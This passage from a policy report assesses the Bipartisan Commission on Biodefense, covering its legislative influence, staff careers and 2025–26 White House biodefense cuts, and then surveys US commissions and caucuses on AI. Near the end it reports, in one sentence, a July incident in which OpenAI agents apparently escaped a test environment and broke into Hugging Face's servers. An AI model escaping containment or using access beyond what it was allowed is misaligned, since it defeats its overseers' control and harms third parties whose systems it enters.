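- **Interested legislators.** Johnson, Ernst and others had their own reasons to care about the subject.
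- **The President's science advisers.** In a November 2016 letter, they gave Obama advice that was similar to the panel's or the same, as Lieberman noted in the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *Incremental progress not enough to handle biological emergencies let alone catastrophic events*.

The science advisers' letter is the easiest to rule out as the original cause because it came months after both bills, though it might have helped the provision survive the final negotiations. The other causes explain why Congress was willing to act on biodefense, but they explain less well why both chambers took up the same specific proposal within seven months of the panel's report.

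The sequence of events suggests that the panel influenced the legislation. After it testified before Johnson's committee, Johnson introduced a bill that included the strategy and council the panel had proposed. The committee wrote in its report that the bill put key recommendations of the panel into law. In the House, the defense proposal followed a hearing devoted to the panel's work. The White House's opposition also suggests that the administration would not have written the strategy without pressure from Congress.

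The panel therefore probably deserves substantial credit for the legal requirement, or at least for getting it passed in 2016. The Hill's *Congress needs to act now to prevent another biodisaster like anthrax, Zika*, an opinion article published soon after the act became law, said the provision implemented a major recommendation of the panel. That description is fair, although the act left out the stronger leadership the panel had considered essential.

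The commission's influence on the strategies themselves is harder to establish. The law required Trump's officials to produce a strategy, and Kadlec, the commission's founder, was running preparedness at the health department by then. He would have brought the same views to the job if the commission had never existed. Biden's officials could draw on the experience of COVID-19.

George made a more direct claim about the Biden administration's pandemic preparedness plan. She said in a 2021 television interview, described in the Atlantic Council's *United States must prepare for three categories of biosecurity threats*, that the plan drew from a commission report. She may be right, but as the commission's director she is not a neutral judge. The best evidence would come from the officials who wrote the plan, or from drafts showing what they changed after reading the commission's report.

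### Is the country safer?

The commission has never claimed that the strategy solved the problem. The first version had been in place for more than a year when COVID-19 emerged, and the commission concluded that the government had not made significant progress in carrying it out. The strategy may have improved some preparations, but it did not produce a well-coordinated response.

The commission has been inconsistent about how much difference earlier government action would have made. In the preface to *Biodefense in Crisis*, the commissioners wrote that the country would have been "much better prepared" if the government had followed their 2015 advice or listened to other experts. A few pages later, the commission made the more defensible claim that "we will never know" how full implementation of the national strategy would have affected the response.

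In October 2021, twenty years after the anthrax attacks, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reported in *Saving Sisyphus* that the government still had no working national system for detecting biological threats. In 2015, the commission had recommended replacing BioWatch, but years of hearings and reports had not produced a working replacement.

The commission's scorecards track whether officials have carried out its advice. A fair test of safety would instead measure outcomes such as how quickly hospitals identify a dangerous infection, how long vaccines take to deliver, and how often laboratories have accidents. An agency could complete every assigned step and still be slow in an outbreak, particularly when the steps are to write a plan or form a committee.

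### A comparison with official commissions

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama argued that government commissions on national security can have real influence, especially after a crisis, when leaders are under pressure to act. When respected people from both parties have agreed on a report, those leaders can support it without seeming to give in to the other side.

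The biodefense commission partly fits this pattern. It began during the Ebola outbreak, and Congress passed the strategy requirement in the year of the Zika outbreak. But it is private, so no president or Congress had asked for its advice or promised to respond. Crises also make a commission's influence harder to measure, because they push officials toward reform while the commission is recommending it.

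The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a useful comparison because it also dealt with a technical threat that involved many agencies. Congress created it in 2018. Its chairs were Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and Congress put more than two dozen of them into the defense act that became law the following January. Those provisions included a Senate-confirmed national cyber director in the White House with a separate office. By 2024 the commission's private successor counted about 80 percent of the recommendations as implemented or close to it.

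The Solarium figure counts both finished and nearly finished work, which is partly why it looks far better than the biodefense commission's three completed items out of 87. The biodefense commission had no "nearly finished" category. Both groups also graded their own recommendations. A commission can improve its score by asking for things agencies already plan to do, or by counting a published plan as a result.

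Still, the gap is too large for scoring to explain entirely. Four sitting members of Congress served on the Solarium commission, so they could promote its proposals from inside the committees that wrote the defense bill. The commission also drafted legal text for them. The biodefense panel had to find sponsors for its ideas, and most of its recommendations were for the White House and federal agencies, which Congress can influence but not run. Its request for Vice Presidential leadership was especially hard to turn into law, whereas the Solarium commission asked for a new office, which Congress can create.

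Adopted reforms can also be undone. In 2025 the Solarium commission's successor reported that nearly a quarter of the recommendations it had rated fully implemented had lost that status. A White House biodefense office had much the same problem.

### Federal biodefense in 2026

Because Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law in 2022, it should have been better protected than the White House posts that earlier presidents had abolished. But its staff fell from 15 in 2024 to two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Several departures in the summer of 2025, including Parker's, left the White House without a senior official for pandemic preparedness or biodefense, as Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* reported.

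The cuts went well beyond that office. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* summarized a Washington Post investigation, published on August 17, 2026, which reported that about 30 people in the White House worked on biological security at the end of Biden's term. Under Trump, there were times when nobody there worked only on it. The administration also broke up parts of the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats.

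It had also cast doubt on a 2024 policy on screening the customers of companies that sell genetic material. Trump called for a revised version by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year after that deadline. A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening Biden's biosecurity policies, which the official called limited, and had been developing its own for more than a year.

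The commission's host responded on September 2 with the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026). The article calls for six immediate steps:

- Put the National Security Advisor in charge of biodefense.
- Add biodefense staff to the National Security Council.
- Update the National Biodefense Strategy and carry it out.
- Have the Pentagon update its 2023 review of biological threats and defenses.
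- Strengthen the FBI's ability to investigate biological incidents and identify those responsible.
- Make biological threats a White House national security priority, so that intelligence agencies devote more resources to them.

The article seems written with Trump's officials in mind. It calls the staff cuts a cause for concern but defends the administration's decision to move pandemic work into the National Security Council, arguing that a separate office had divided it from the rest of biodefense. It closes by mentioning that Trump wrote about bioterrorism in a book published in 2000. This is a sensible way to approach an administration that has little reason to listen to most of the commission's Republicans, but it makes the reorganization sound tidier than it does in the Post's account, which describes closed offices and missing staff.

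Two of the six steps, White House leadership and a comprehensive strategy, were among the panel's main requests in 2015. The strategy is the commission's clearest success, but each new administration has to decide whether to update it, pay for it and assign people to carry it out. The Atlantic Council also lists a report marking 25 years since the anthrax attacks, in which the commission concludes that the country is still unprepared for another such attack.

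The administration has started to rebuild some of what it cut. It reopened the pandemic office in the spring of 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico reported in August that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The commission may have encouraged this work, but Ebola and AI models' growing abilities in biology are more obvious causes.

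In October, Panjabi (2026), the newest commissioner, argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that protecting against biological misuse of AI will take more than voluntary safeguards. He called for clear triggers for government action before a crisis. The pandemic office, by contrast, reopened only after people had started catching Ebola.

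## Movement of people between the commission and government

Panjabi had already run biodefense in Biden's White House when he joined the commission, so he brought recent government experience to it. In the Atlantic Council's announcement of his appointment, he said he had found the commission's work "incredibly helpful" in his White House job.

Much the same is true of its other well-known people, so it is hard to tell what the commission does for the experts who pass through it. It might train them to do work they couldn't do before. It might make officials more willing to trust them without adding to what they know. Or it might just gather people who would have had similar careers anyway. The list of distinguished names would look the same in all three cases.

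### Nine careers

The table covers nine people, from commissioners to junior staff. The name in parentheses is the president whose administration or transition team chose the person, and "Congress" marks a job on a committee's staff.

| Person | Government work before | Role at the commission | Government work during or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kadlec | White House biodefense director, 2002–05, and senior director, 2007–09 (Bush) | Founding staff director, 2014 | Senate Intelligence Committee, from January 2015 (Congress); assistant secretary for preparedness, health department, 2017–21 (Trump); assistant secretary of defense, since December 2025 (Trump) |
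| Lisa Monaco | Homeland security adviser, 2013–17 (Obama) | Commissioner until early 2021 | Deputy attorney general, 2021–25 (Biden) |
| Kenneth Wainstein | Homeland security adviser, 2008–09 (Bush) | Commissioner, 2014–22 and since March 2025 | Under secretary for intelligence, Homeland Security, 2022–25 (Biden) |
| Gerald Parker | Senior preparedness post, health department (Bush); deputy assistant secretary of defense (Obama) | Ex officio member until 2025 | Health department adviser, August 2020–February 2021 (Trump); chair of the federal biosecurity board (Biden); senior director, National Security Council, February–July 2025 (Trump) |
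| Rajesh Panjabi | Malaria coordinator, then White House senior director for biodefense (Biden) | Ex officio member by 2024; commissioner since February 2026 | None |
| Asha George | House homeland security committee, 2007–11 (Congress) | Co-director from 2014; executive director since 2018 | Transition team, 2020–21, and an expert group at Homeland Security, 2023–25 (Biden) |
| Ellen Carlin | House homeland security committee, more than five years (Congress) | Co-director from 2014, for several years | None listed |
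| John O'Brien | None listed | Research associate by March 2021; now associate director | None listed |
| Robert Bradley | Senate homeland security committee (Congress) | Policy associate by March 2021; now associate director | None listed |

Four of the nine people in the table took senior federal jobs after joining the commission: Kadlec, Monaco, Wainstein and Parker. All four had held such jobs before. Nobody in the table used the commission to move from a junior government job to a senior one.

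Kadlec's earlier work for Richard Burr explains his move to the Senate much better than his short time with the commission does. When the panel first met, the biotechnology trade association BIO announced that Kadlec, a former White House official, would direct the panel's study. Within weeks he had left for the Senate Intelligence Committee, whose new chairman was Burr. Kadlec had run the staff of Burr's bioterrorism subcommittee about a decade earlier. Burr had also been the panel's opening witness, which makes it easy to give the commission too much credit for the move.

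Kadlec seems not to have regarded the panel he founded as an important credential. People usually list credentials that they think helped their careers, but the career summary that Kadlec gave Congress in 2022 leaves out the panel, even though it includes his consulting firm and a posting as a flight surgeon in the 1980s. Parker's biography on the page for the National Academies' Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats, which he chairs, also leaves out the commission, although he advised it for about a decade.

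At first, the panel relied on its members' reputations because it was new and had none of its own. Its launch announcement, for example, identified Wainstein as Bush's former homeland security adviser (Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, 2014).

Presidents of both parties have appointed people from the commission. Trump chose Kadlec and Parker, and Biden chose Monaco and Wainstein, who is a Republican. Both of Trump's choices came from the technical side of the commission. Kadlec is a physician and Parker is a veterinarian, and both had long military careers. They were acceptable to Trump, while the former Republican politicians on the commission have mostly opposed him. A commission that wants to reach an administration like Trump's may do better through its experts than through its famous members.

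Kadlec, the commission's founder, now holds a senior job in that administration, though biodefense is only part of his work. According to the Senate Republican Leader's *President Trump's Senate-Confirmed Civilian Nominations*, the Senate confirmed him by 53 votes to 43. It approved 96 other nominations in the same vote, so we can't infer from the result what Democrats thought of him. In April, he spoke to a House subcommittee about nuclear deterrence (Kadlec, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*). If the commission wants him as a commissioner, it will probably have to wait until he leaves office.

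### The staff directors

The evidence for certification is stronger among the staff. In the résumé that the U.S. Congress (2025) published for a hearing, George listed five appearances before congressional committees from 2019 to 2023, all as the commission's director, and none earlier. She also joined the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, several National Academies committees and Biden's transition team for the Department of Homeland Security. From 2023 she sat on an expert group that advised the department's intelligence office, which Wainstein then ran.

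The commission probably did more for George's standing than for Ridge's or Shalala's. She already had some reputation in 2014, because as a House aide she had been the main author of a 2010 bipartisan bill on preventing attacks with weapons of mass destruction. But congressional aides work in their members' names, and the commission gave her a public position of her own.

George's fellow director, Carlin, came from the same House committee. According to Think Global Health's *Ellen P. Carlin*, she handled biodefense there under Peter King, a New York Republican. George had been a subcommittee staff director when Democrats controlled the House. The panel therefore paired staff directors from opposite sides of one committee, much as it paired its chairs. This may have mattered as much as the choice of chairs, since the two women drafted the text that both parties would read.

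Carlin's career also provides the clearest example of training, though it came before she joined the panel. A veterinarian, she came to Congress on a fellowship from two scientific associations and stayed long enough to become senior professional staff. The fellowship let someone with technical knowledge learn how Congress works by working in one of its offices. Some AI policy fellowships now do the same.

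After the commission, Carlin went into consulting, taught at Cornell and co-wrote a book on why disaster policy keeps failing. BIO's *Ellen P. Carlin, DVM* describes her years as co-director, so she still presents the role as a credential. Neither profile lists a later government job.

### Gerald Parker's six months in the White House

Parker had strong credibility with both parties. He spent more than 36 years in federal service, 26 of them on active duty in the Army, and held senior posts under Bush and Obama. In August 2020 he became an adviser to Kadlec, then the health department's preparedness chief, and he stayed until a few weeks after Biden took office. Under Biden he led the federal biosecurity board while it drew up advice on research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

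CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker to lead the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (*Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*). Ashish Jha, who had coordinated Biden's COVID-19 response and often criticized Trump's appointments, called Parker "a very good choice" and "deeply knowledgeable, serious, not particularly partisan." The commission wants its people to have this reputation, but CBS traced Parker's to his government service and his work at Texas A&M, and did not mention the commission.

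Parker became senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response on the National Security Council staff, not head of the pandemic office as the report had said. A former leader of the office explained this in Think Global Health, adding that the office had no director after Trump's inauguration. Officials told STAT that the White House had never corrected the earlier reports. In July 2026, NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* still described Parker as the official Trump had appointed to lead the office.

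The law required the White House to maintain the pandemic office, but Parker's directorate existed only because the President wanted it. The six employees who remained in the pandemic office from Biden's term had all left by the end of June, and Parker took over some of its work without getting a staff to do it.

Parker resigned in July. Katherine Eban first reported the resignation on July 30 in STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*, which the newsletter writer hogvet51 quoted at length in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. Eban wrote that the White House had "stymied" Parker for months as he tried to build up his directorate. By the end he had no administrative staff of his own and could not bring in more officials, and when he left, one part-time employee remained.

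The White House called the claim that it had lost biosecurity expertise "fake news" and said it had moved the work to the Homeland Security Council. Several officials replied that the directorate had no working staff, wherever it was on the organization chart. They spoke anonymously, and the former leader of the pandemic office had served under Biden, so none of these accounts is neutral. But the accounts agree on the main point, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported that the White House had shut a National Security Council unit for health security.

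It's less clear why Parker could not hire anyone. The administration was shrinking the whole National Security Council staff that spring, so it may not have singled him out, but nobody with power over hiring made an exception for him because of his reputation. His cross-party credibility made him easier to appoint and gave Democrats a reason to welcome him, but to get anything done he also needed employees, a budget and the support of someone close to the President.

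In 2016, Parker told Congress why the panel did not want another White House biodefense adviser. Nine years later he took a similar job, and the post failed within a single administration. His experience supports the panel's view that such posts do not last.

In July 2026, the White House filled the vacancy in its pandemic office with Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official who had publicly aligned herself with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A former official told NOTUS that the administration seemed to want someone it could trust. Other former officials called Brenner experienced and capable, but like Parker, she started with almost no staff. The administration's trust may help her more than Parker's reputation helped him, or the same shortage of staff may limit her.

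Parker has gone back to Texas A&M, where he directs a center on biosecurity and pandemic policy.

### Interns and junior staff

The commission has had very few junior people, whereas an organization that trained experts would normally have a steady supply of them. The following posts appear in the commission's staff lists and in a recent job advertisement.

| Date | Junior posts |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | One staff assistant, one intern |
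| Spring 2016 | One coordinator |
| March 2021 | One policy associate, one research associate |
| May 2026 | None below assistant director |
| Fall 2026 | Internship; number of places not given |

Patricia de la Sota was both the staff assistant in 2015 and the coordinator in 2016, so only four named people held all the posts before 2026. The real total is probably higher, because interns who came and went between these dates would not appear. Still, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense listed just one intern in its first report, Stephanie Marks, who already had a law degree.

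The commission has also looked outside for people to lead its research. Around the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, it advertised for a director of policy and research. It had a deputy executive director, Ambika Bumb, in 2022, and in March 2024 it was seeking someone for a new deputy director position (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2024). By May 2026, its staff list included no deputy.

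The fall 2026 internship is part of a program run by the Atlantic Council, which hosts the commission. It offered $18.50 an hour for at least four days a week in the council's Washington office, and applicants had to have reached at least the third year of college. An intern working four eight-hour days a week would earn $592 a week before tax, and would need 14 to 17 weeks to earn what a panel member received for a single event in 2015.

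Interns do substantial work. They help research and draft material for the commission's reports, prepare memos and talking points, summarize congressional hearings, and help the staff take recommendations to Congress and federal agencies. But the advertisement does not mention a course of study, an assigned mentor or help finding a government job afterward. The host says the Scowcroft Center is dedicated to "the mentorship of the next generation of leaders," but this is a statement of values from its standard description of the center, which would appear under an announcement on any subject.

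The commission does not seem to offer a fellowship either. Its program page lists reports, events, a podcast about diseases in films and television, and a graphic novel on the history of germ warfare. These could interest students in biodefense but would not prepare them to work in it.

The closest thing to a curriculum is a set of presentations George gave to congressional staff, "Biodefense 101" in 2019 and 2025 and one on the main pandemic preparedness law in 2023. These are a good use of her time because aides change jobs often, and a new one may have to handle biodefense along with several other subjects. But three sessions in seven years is a small program, and there is no published information on who attended or what they learned.

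### Learning by doing the work

Much of what a policy expert needs to know is hard to teach in a course, such as which committee controls a program, how long a memo a senator will read, and when a technically correct recommendation has no chance of being adopted. People usually learn these things by drafting documents and watching experienced colleagues change them. A staff of four could therefore be a very good place to learn, because everyone on it has to do important work.

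Working for leaders from both parties might teach staff a skill that an ordinary job in Congress does not, probably how to write for both sides. A young aide to a Democratic senator learns to write for Democrats, but at the commission the same person has to write a draft that both Ridge and Shalala can defend, and so has to learn which phrases would make either side suspicious.

O'Brien, the best example, came from research. The commission's biography of him, *John T. O'Brien, MS*, lists no government job. He had studied detection methods for viruses such as Zika, contributed to an index of countries' health security, and, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, researched what AI means for biosecurity. That last work gives the commission some AI knowledge on its staff. In 2022, as a research associate, he spoke for the commission at a military medicine symposium. He has since become head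 of research, written articles with George on biological threats, and begun a doctorate in virology at Oxford.

Bradley's progress is less informative because he arrived with political experience. According to the Atlantic Council's *Robert Bradley*, he had worked for the Senate homeland security committee on emerging threats and emergency management. He presented the commission's report on agricultural universities at a conference in 2022, and he now leads its outreach to federal policymakers. The commission has given him more responsibility, but he probably learned many of the skills he uses while working for the Senate.

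The two men's long service helps the commission, which needs people who remember what it recommended and why. But because they have stayed, neither has yet taken what he learned into government. The leaders of a program meant to supply the government with experts would want people like them to leave after two or three years, and would need the money and patience to keep replacing them.

The commission could test whether it trains people by recording where its interns and junior staff go next. A better test would compare them with similar applicants who were rejected, since talented people might do well anyway. The Atlantic Council says it receives a large number of applications for the internship, so there should be plenty of narrowly rejected applicants to track. But with only a few interns at a time, it would take years to have enough people to compare.

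## Commissions and paired leaders in AI policy so far

Congress has created one commission on AI and another on biotechnology that also studied AI. The House has had a bipartisan task force, legislators have proposed several more bodies, and two former congressmen, one from each party, run a campaign group. These efforts have used most parts of the biodefense commission's design, but no single body has yet combined them. Congress's two commissions focused mainly on staying ahead of China and gave much less attention to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system.

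### The National Security Commission on AI and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defense authorization act of 2018. The commission's mandate, quoted in its organizational papers (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2020), was to find ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. Unlike the biodefense panel, which was formed to address a danger, the commission was meant to advance a technology Congress wanted.

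The commission had 15 members. The final act, like a draft bill posted by the Office of Senator Ernst, let the secretary of defense choose two and the secretary of commerce one. The chairmen and senior minority members of six congressional committees chose the other 12, one each. No rule limited either party's share, and Republicans held nine of the 15 picks when the act passed.

But the picks were not very partisan. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, chose Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, according to C4ISRNET's *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission* (2018). Schmidt had supported Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. The committee's senior Democrat, Adam Smith, chose Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

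Schmidt became chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, became vice chair (Doubleday, 2019, *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI*). Neither had held elected office, and they did not represent opposite parties. The commission still had a friendly audience. When four of its members testified to a House panel, the chairman welcomed them from "a commission created by this committee," according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. The committee had a reason to read advice it had asked for, an advantage the biodefense commission has never had.

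It also had more money. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* put its budget at $10 million for 22 months. That is about $5.5 million a year, more than twice what the biodefense commission now gets from its main funder. But the schedule was unrealistic. The full membership became public in January 2019, four months before the interim report was due. The final report was due in October 2020 but came out in March 2021.

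That report is more than 700 pages long. Its first half is about defending the country, and its second is about winning a technology competition, above all with China. The commission also addressed some safety questions. For example, it wanted better testing of military AI and said only humans should authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

Its official status also had a drawback. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued for the commission's records, and a federal judge ruled that the commission had to release documents and open its meetings. The organizational papers quoted above became public through that lawsuit. The biodefense commission also holds public meetings, but as a private group it isn't legally required to open its files.

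The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became its head. In one respect the project is the closest AI equivalent of the biodefense commission, because it is a private standing body that can keep pressing for recommendations after the first report. But it lacks a pair of political leaders from opposite parties, it depends on Schmidt, whose fortune came from an AI company, and its main concern is still competition with other countries.

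### The House task force and the Senate forums

The House came closer to pairing leaders by party. In February 2024 the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a task force with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who studied computer science, was co-chair. The task force does not seem to have had a dedicated professional staff.

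The task force published 89 recommendations in December 2024, then ended with that Congress. Its report has chapters on subjects as varied as farming, energy and financial services, but none on loss of control.

A year later, House Democrats set up their own AI commission. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported that Democrats from the old task force would have "key roles" and that the commission would cover subjects Republicans did not prioritize. Lieu, who had worked alongside Obernolte, now led the commission with two other Democrats. The task force had capable leaders and equal numbers of members from each party, but it had no way to continue once the House leadership lost interest.

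The Senate's main effort was a series of AI forums in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the decision to do much of this work in private a "consequential mistake." Rotenberg led the privacy group when it sued Schmidt's commission, so he has been consistent on this point. Senators may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders then cannot tell which ideas came from AI companies.

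### The commission Congress did not create

Lieu had proposed something more formal in June 2023, when he introduced a bill for a national AI commission with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Eshoo. The *National AI Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023) has a much stricter party rule than the 2018 law. Each party would have ten of the 20 commissioners, and the members would elect one co-chair from each party's appointees.

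The appointment formula was more complicated:

| Who appoints | Seats |
|---|---|
| President, free choice | 4 |
| President, from lists supplied by the other party's leaders in Congress | 4 |
| Republican leaders in the House and Senate | 3 each |
| Democratic leaders in the House and Senate | 3 each |

The two opposition leaders would each have given the president five names, and he would have had to choose two from each list. This would have stopped a president from picking only members of the other party who agreed with him. But the bill set no penalty for missing its 45-day appointment deadline, so a president who disliked the commission could have stalled it by not appointing anyone.

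Lieu and his cosponsors also tried to balance expertise. Members needed a background in computing, civil society, industry and workforce, or government, and no one background could account for a majority. The biodefense commission would fail this test, since all ten of its commissioners have worked in government. However, the rule would have been hard to apply because many candidates have more than one of these backgrounds.

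The commission would have had a staff director and could have borrowed federal employees. It would have had six months to write an interim report, six more for a final one and another year for a follow-up, after which it would have closed. Agencies would have had to give it information on request. If it could not get documents or testimony, it could only have reported this to congressional committees and investigators.

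The bill required the final report to set out "a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework," so before the commission met, Congress would already have decided that regulation was necessary. Members who doubted the need for regulation would have had little reason to take part. ProPublica's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists five Democratic and four Republican cosponsors, but no action after the bill went to a House committee on the day Lieu introduced it.

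Support from both parties was not enough to pass Lieu's commission. Schmidt's commission became law as part of a defense bill that Congress had to pass anyway, while Lieu's was in a standalone bill. That bill also proposed regulating AI instead of promoting it, which probably made it harder to pass.

### Legislators as commissioners

A defense bill also created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose tasks include finding ways to "preserve American dominance" in biotechnology. Its four serving legislators are a Republican and a Democrat from each chamber. Young is the chair, and Michelle Rozo, who is not a legislator, is the vice chair. Schmidt, who founded the private commission, is also a member and has now served on both official ones.

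The commission published papers on AI and biology in January 2024 and its final report in April 2025. It asked for at least $15 billion over five years and argued that the country had to innovate faster while slowing China down. That month, the commission's four legislators introduced a bill for a White House office to coordinate biotechnology. By September 2025, members of Congress had turned about half of the report's recommendations into bills, and in December more than a dozen became law in the next defense act.

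The biotechnology commission has had a much faster start than the biodefense commission did. As with the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the people who approved its recommendations could introduce them as bills themselves. It also asked for money and support for an industry, which legislators usually find easier to approve than new duties for agencies.

Preventing misuse had to compete with that goal. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (2024) supported many of the commission's ideas on AI but urged it to give priority to two kinds of pandemic risk. The commission is due to dissolve this month. Its legislators can continue the work in Congress, but without a commission staff.

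### Proposals in 2026

Senators from both parties proposed two more commissions this year. In March, Rounds and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill for an Economy of the Future Commission, days after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban* (Rundle, 2026) reports that Warner compared the idea to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and spoke of "almost existential questions," while Rounds raised the problem of autonomous weapons. The bill covers jobs, training, taxes and competitiveness, but neither of those concerns.

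Narrowing the subject probably made support easier to find. *Warner, Rounds Unveil Bipartisan Plan to Prepare American Workers* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) lists endorsements from Google, Meta, Microsoft and two groups that want stronger AI safeguards. The lobbying arm of Schmidt's private project also endorsed the plan. Obernolte and the Democrat Sara Jacobs introduced a House version in April, according to *House Companion Proposal Aims to Launch Commission to Study AI* (MeriTalk, 2026). Neither version appears to have left committee.

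The party balance would depend on who controls Congress. The bill's text gives the Senate majority leader and the House speaker three appointments each, and the minority leaders two each. In March this would have given Republicans six of the ten picks. Democrats won both chambers in November and would have six next year, which may make the bill less appealing to Republicans who liked it in the spring.

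Each leader would have to choose exactly one serving legislator, according to the *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office. Each party would have a co-chair, and four deputy cabinet secretaries would be non-voting members, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to establish the Economy of the Future Commission*. Those four would be ex officio members in the ordinary sense, serving because of the offices they hold, unlike the biodefense commission's advisers. The commission would have $5.25 million, report after seven and 13 months, and then close.

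In July, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, proposed a commission of 17 experts on the ethics of new technologies. It would last until 2032, much longer than the other proposed commissions, but would receive only $2 million a year. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) quoted two academics who welcomed the idea but had doubts about the details. Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist, wanted AI developers to take part because the other participants would need to understand the technology. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics, warned that the members could be "fairly partisan" if one party controlled most of the appointments.

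Neither bill focuses mainly on catastrophic risk, but Zoë Baird, a senior fellow at the liberal Center for American Progress, has proposed a commission that would. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for a bipartisan body of committee leaders, former officials, companies, public interest groups and independent experts, with six months to produce its first report. The commission would consider what government should do, what developers owe the public, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird wants agreements with China partly because she thinks China also has reasons to avoid losing control of AI.

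Baird also describes a precedent for starting a commission privately. The Markle Foundation, which she used to lead, set up a task force on information and terrorism in April 2002, before there was an official commission on the September 11 attacks. She says agencies began using the task force's ideas on sharing intelligence, and the 9/11 Commission later took them up. Baird has a stake in this account, but the sequence is plausible. A private group can start work before Congress agrees on a mandate, then hand over what it has done.

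Some Democrats would rather put the work inside Congress. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the same idea in a letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to be majority leader. But he wrote that the committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Republicans would have good reason to distrust a committee with that purpose.

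Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house technical advisory office that Congress closed in 1995. It could supply the permanent experts that a committee lacks.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on November 19, is the only new body that already exists. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Seven of its 26 members are Republicans, which is a respectable number given the White House's opposition to strict AI rules, but far from an even split. Its founders cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Whitesides named "loss of control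 over advanced systems" as one of the dangers (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

The caucus plans to help write legislation and to bring developers, officials and independent experts together after serious incidents. An older AI caucus, with two chairs from each party, exists mainly to inform members, according to the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. One of its chairs, McCaul, questioned the biodefense panel's plan for the Vice President in 2015.

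### Two former congressmen and their campaign money

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, use paired leadership to influence elections. In late 2025 they announced a nonprofit and two fundraising groups, with a goal of $50 million, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. By the end of June 2026, their organization, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million.

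Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes three linked super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Stewart leads one that supports Republicans, Carson leads one that supports Democrats, and the third supports both parties.

Ridge and Shalala put their names to the same advice, while Carson and Stewart can each speak to their own side. Deseret News (2026) reported that Stewart's committee spent nearly $880,000 in one week on ads for Representative Celeste Maloy in a Republican primary in Utah. A voter could see an ad from a Utah Republican's group without learning that a Democrat helped found the network behind it.

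The group's funding is a problem. In April, its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its own business. The biodefense commission has faced a similar conflict of interest involving vaccine makers, but on a much smaller scale.

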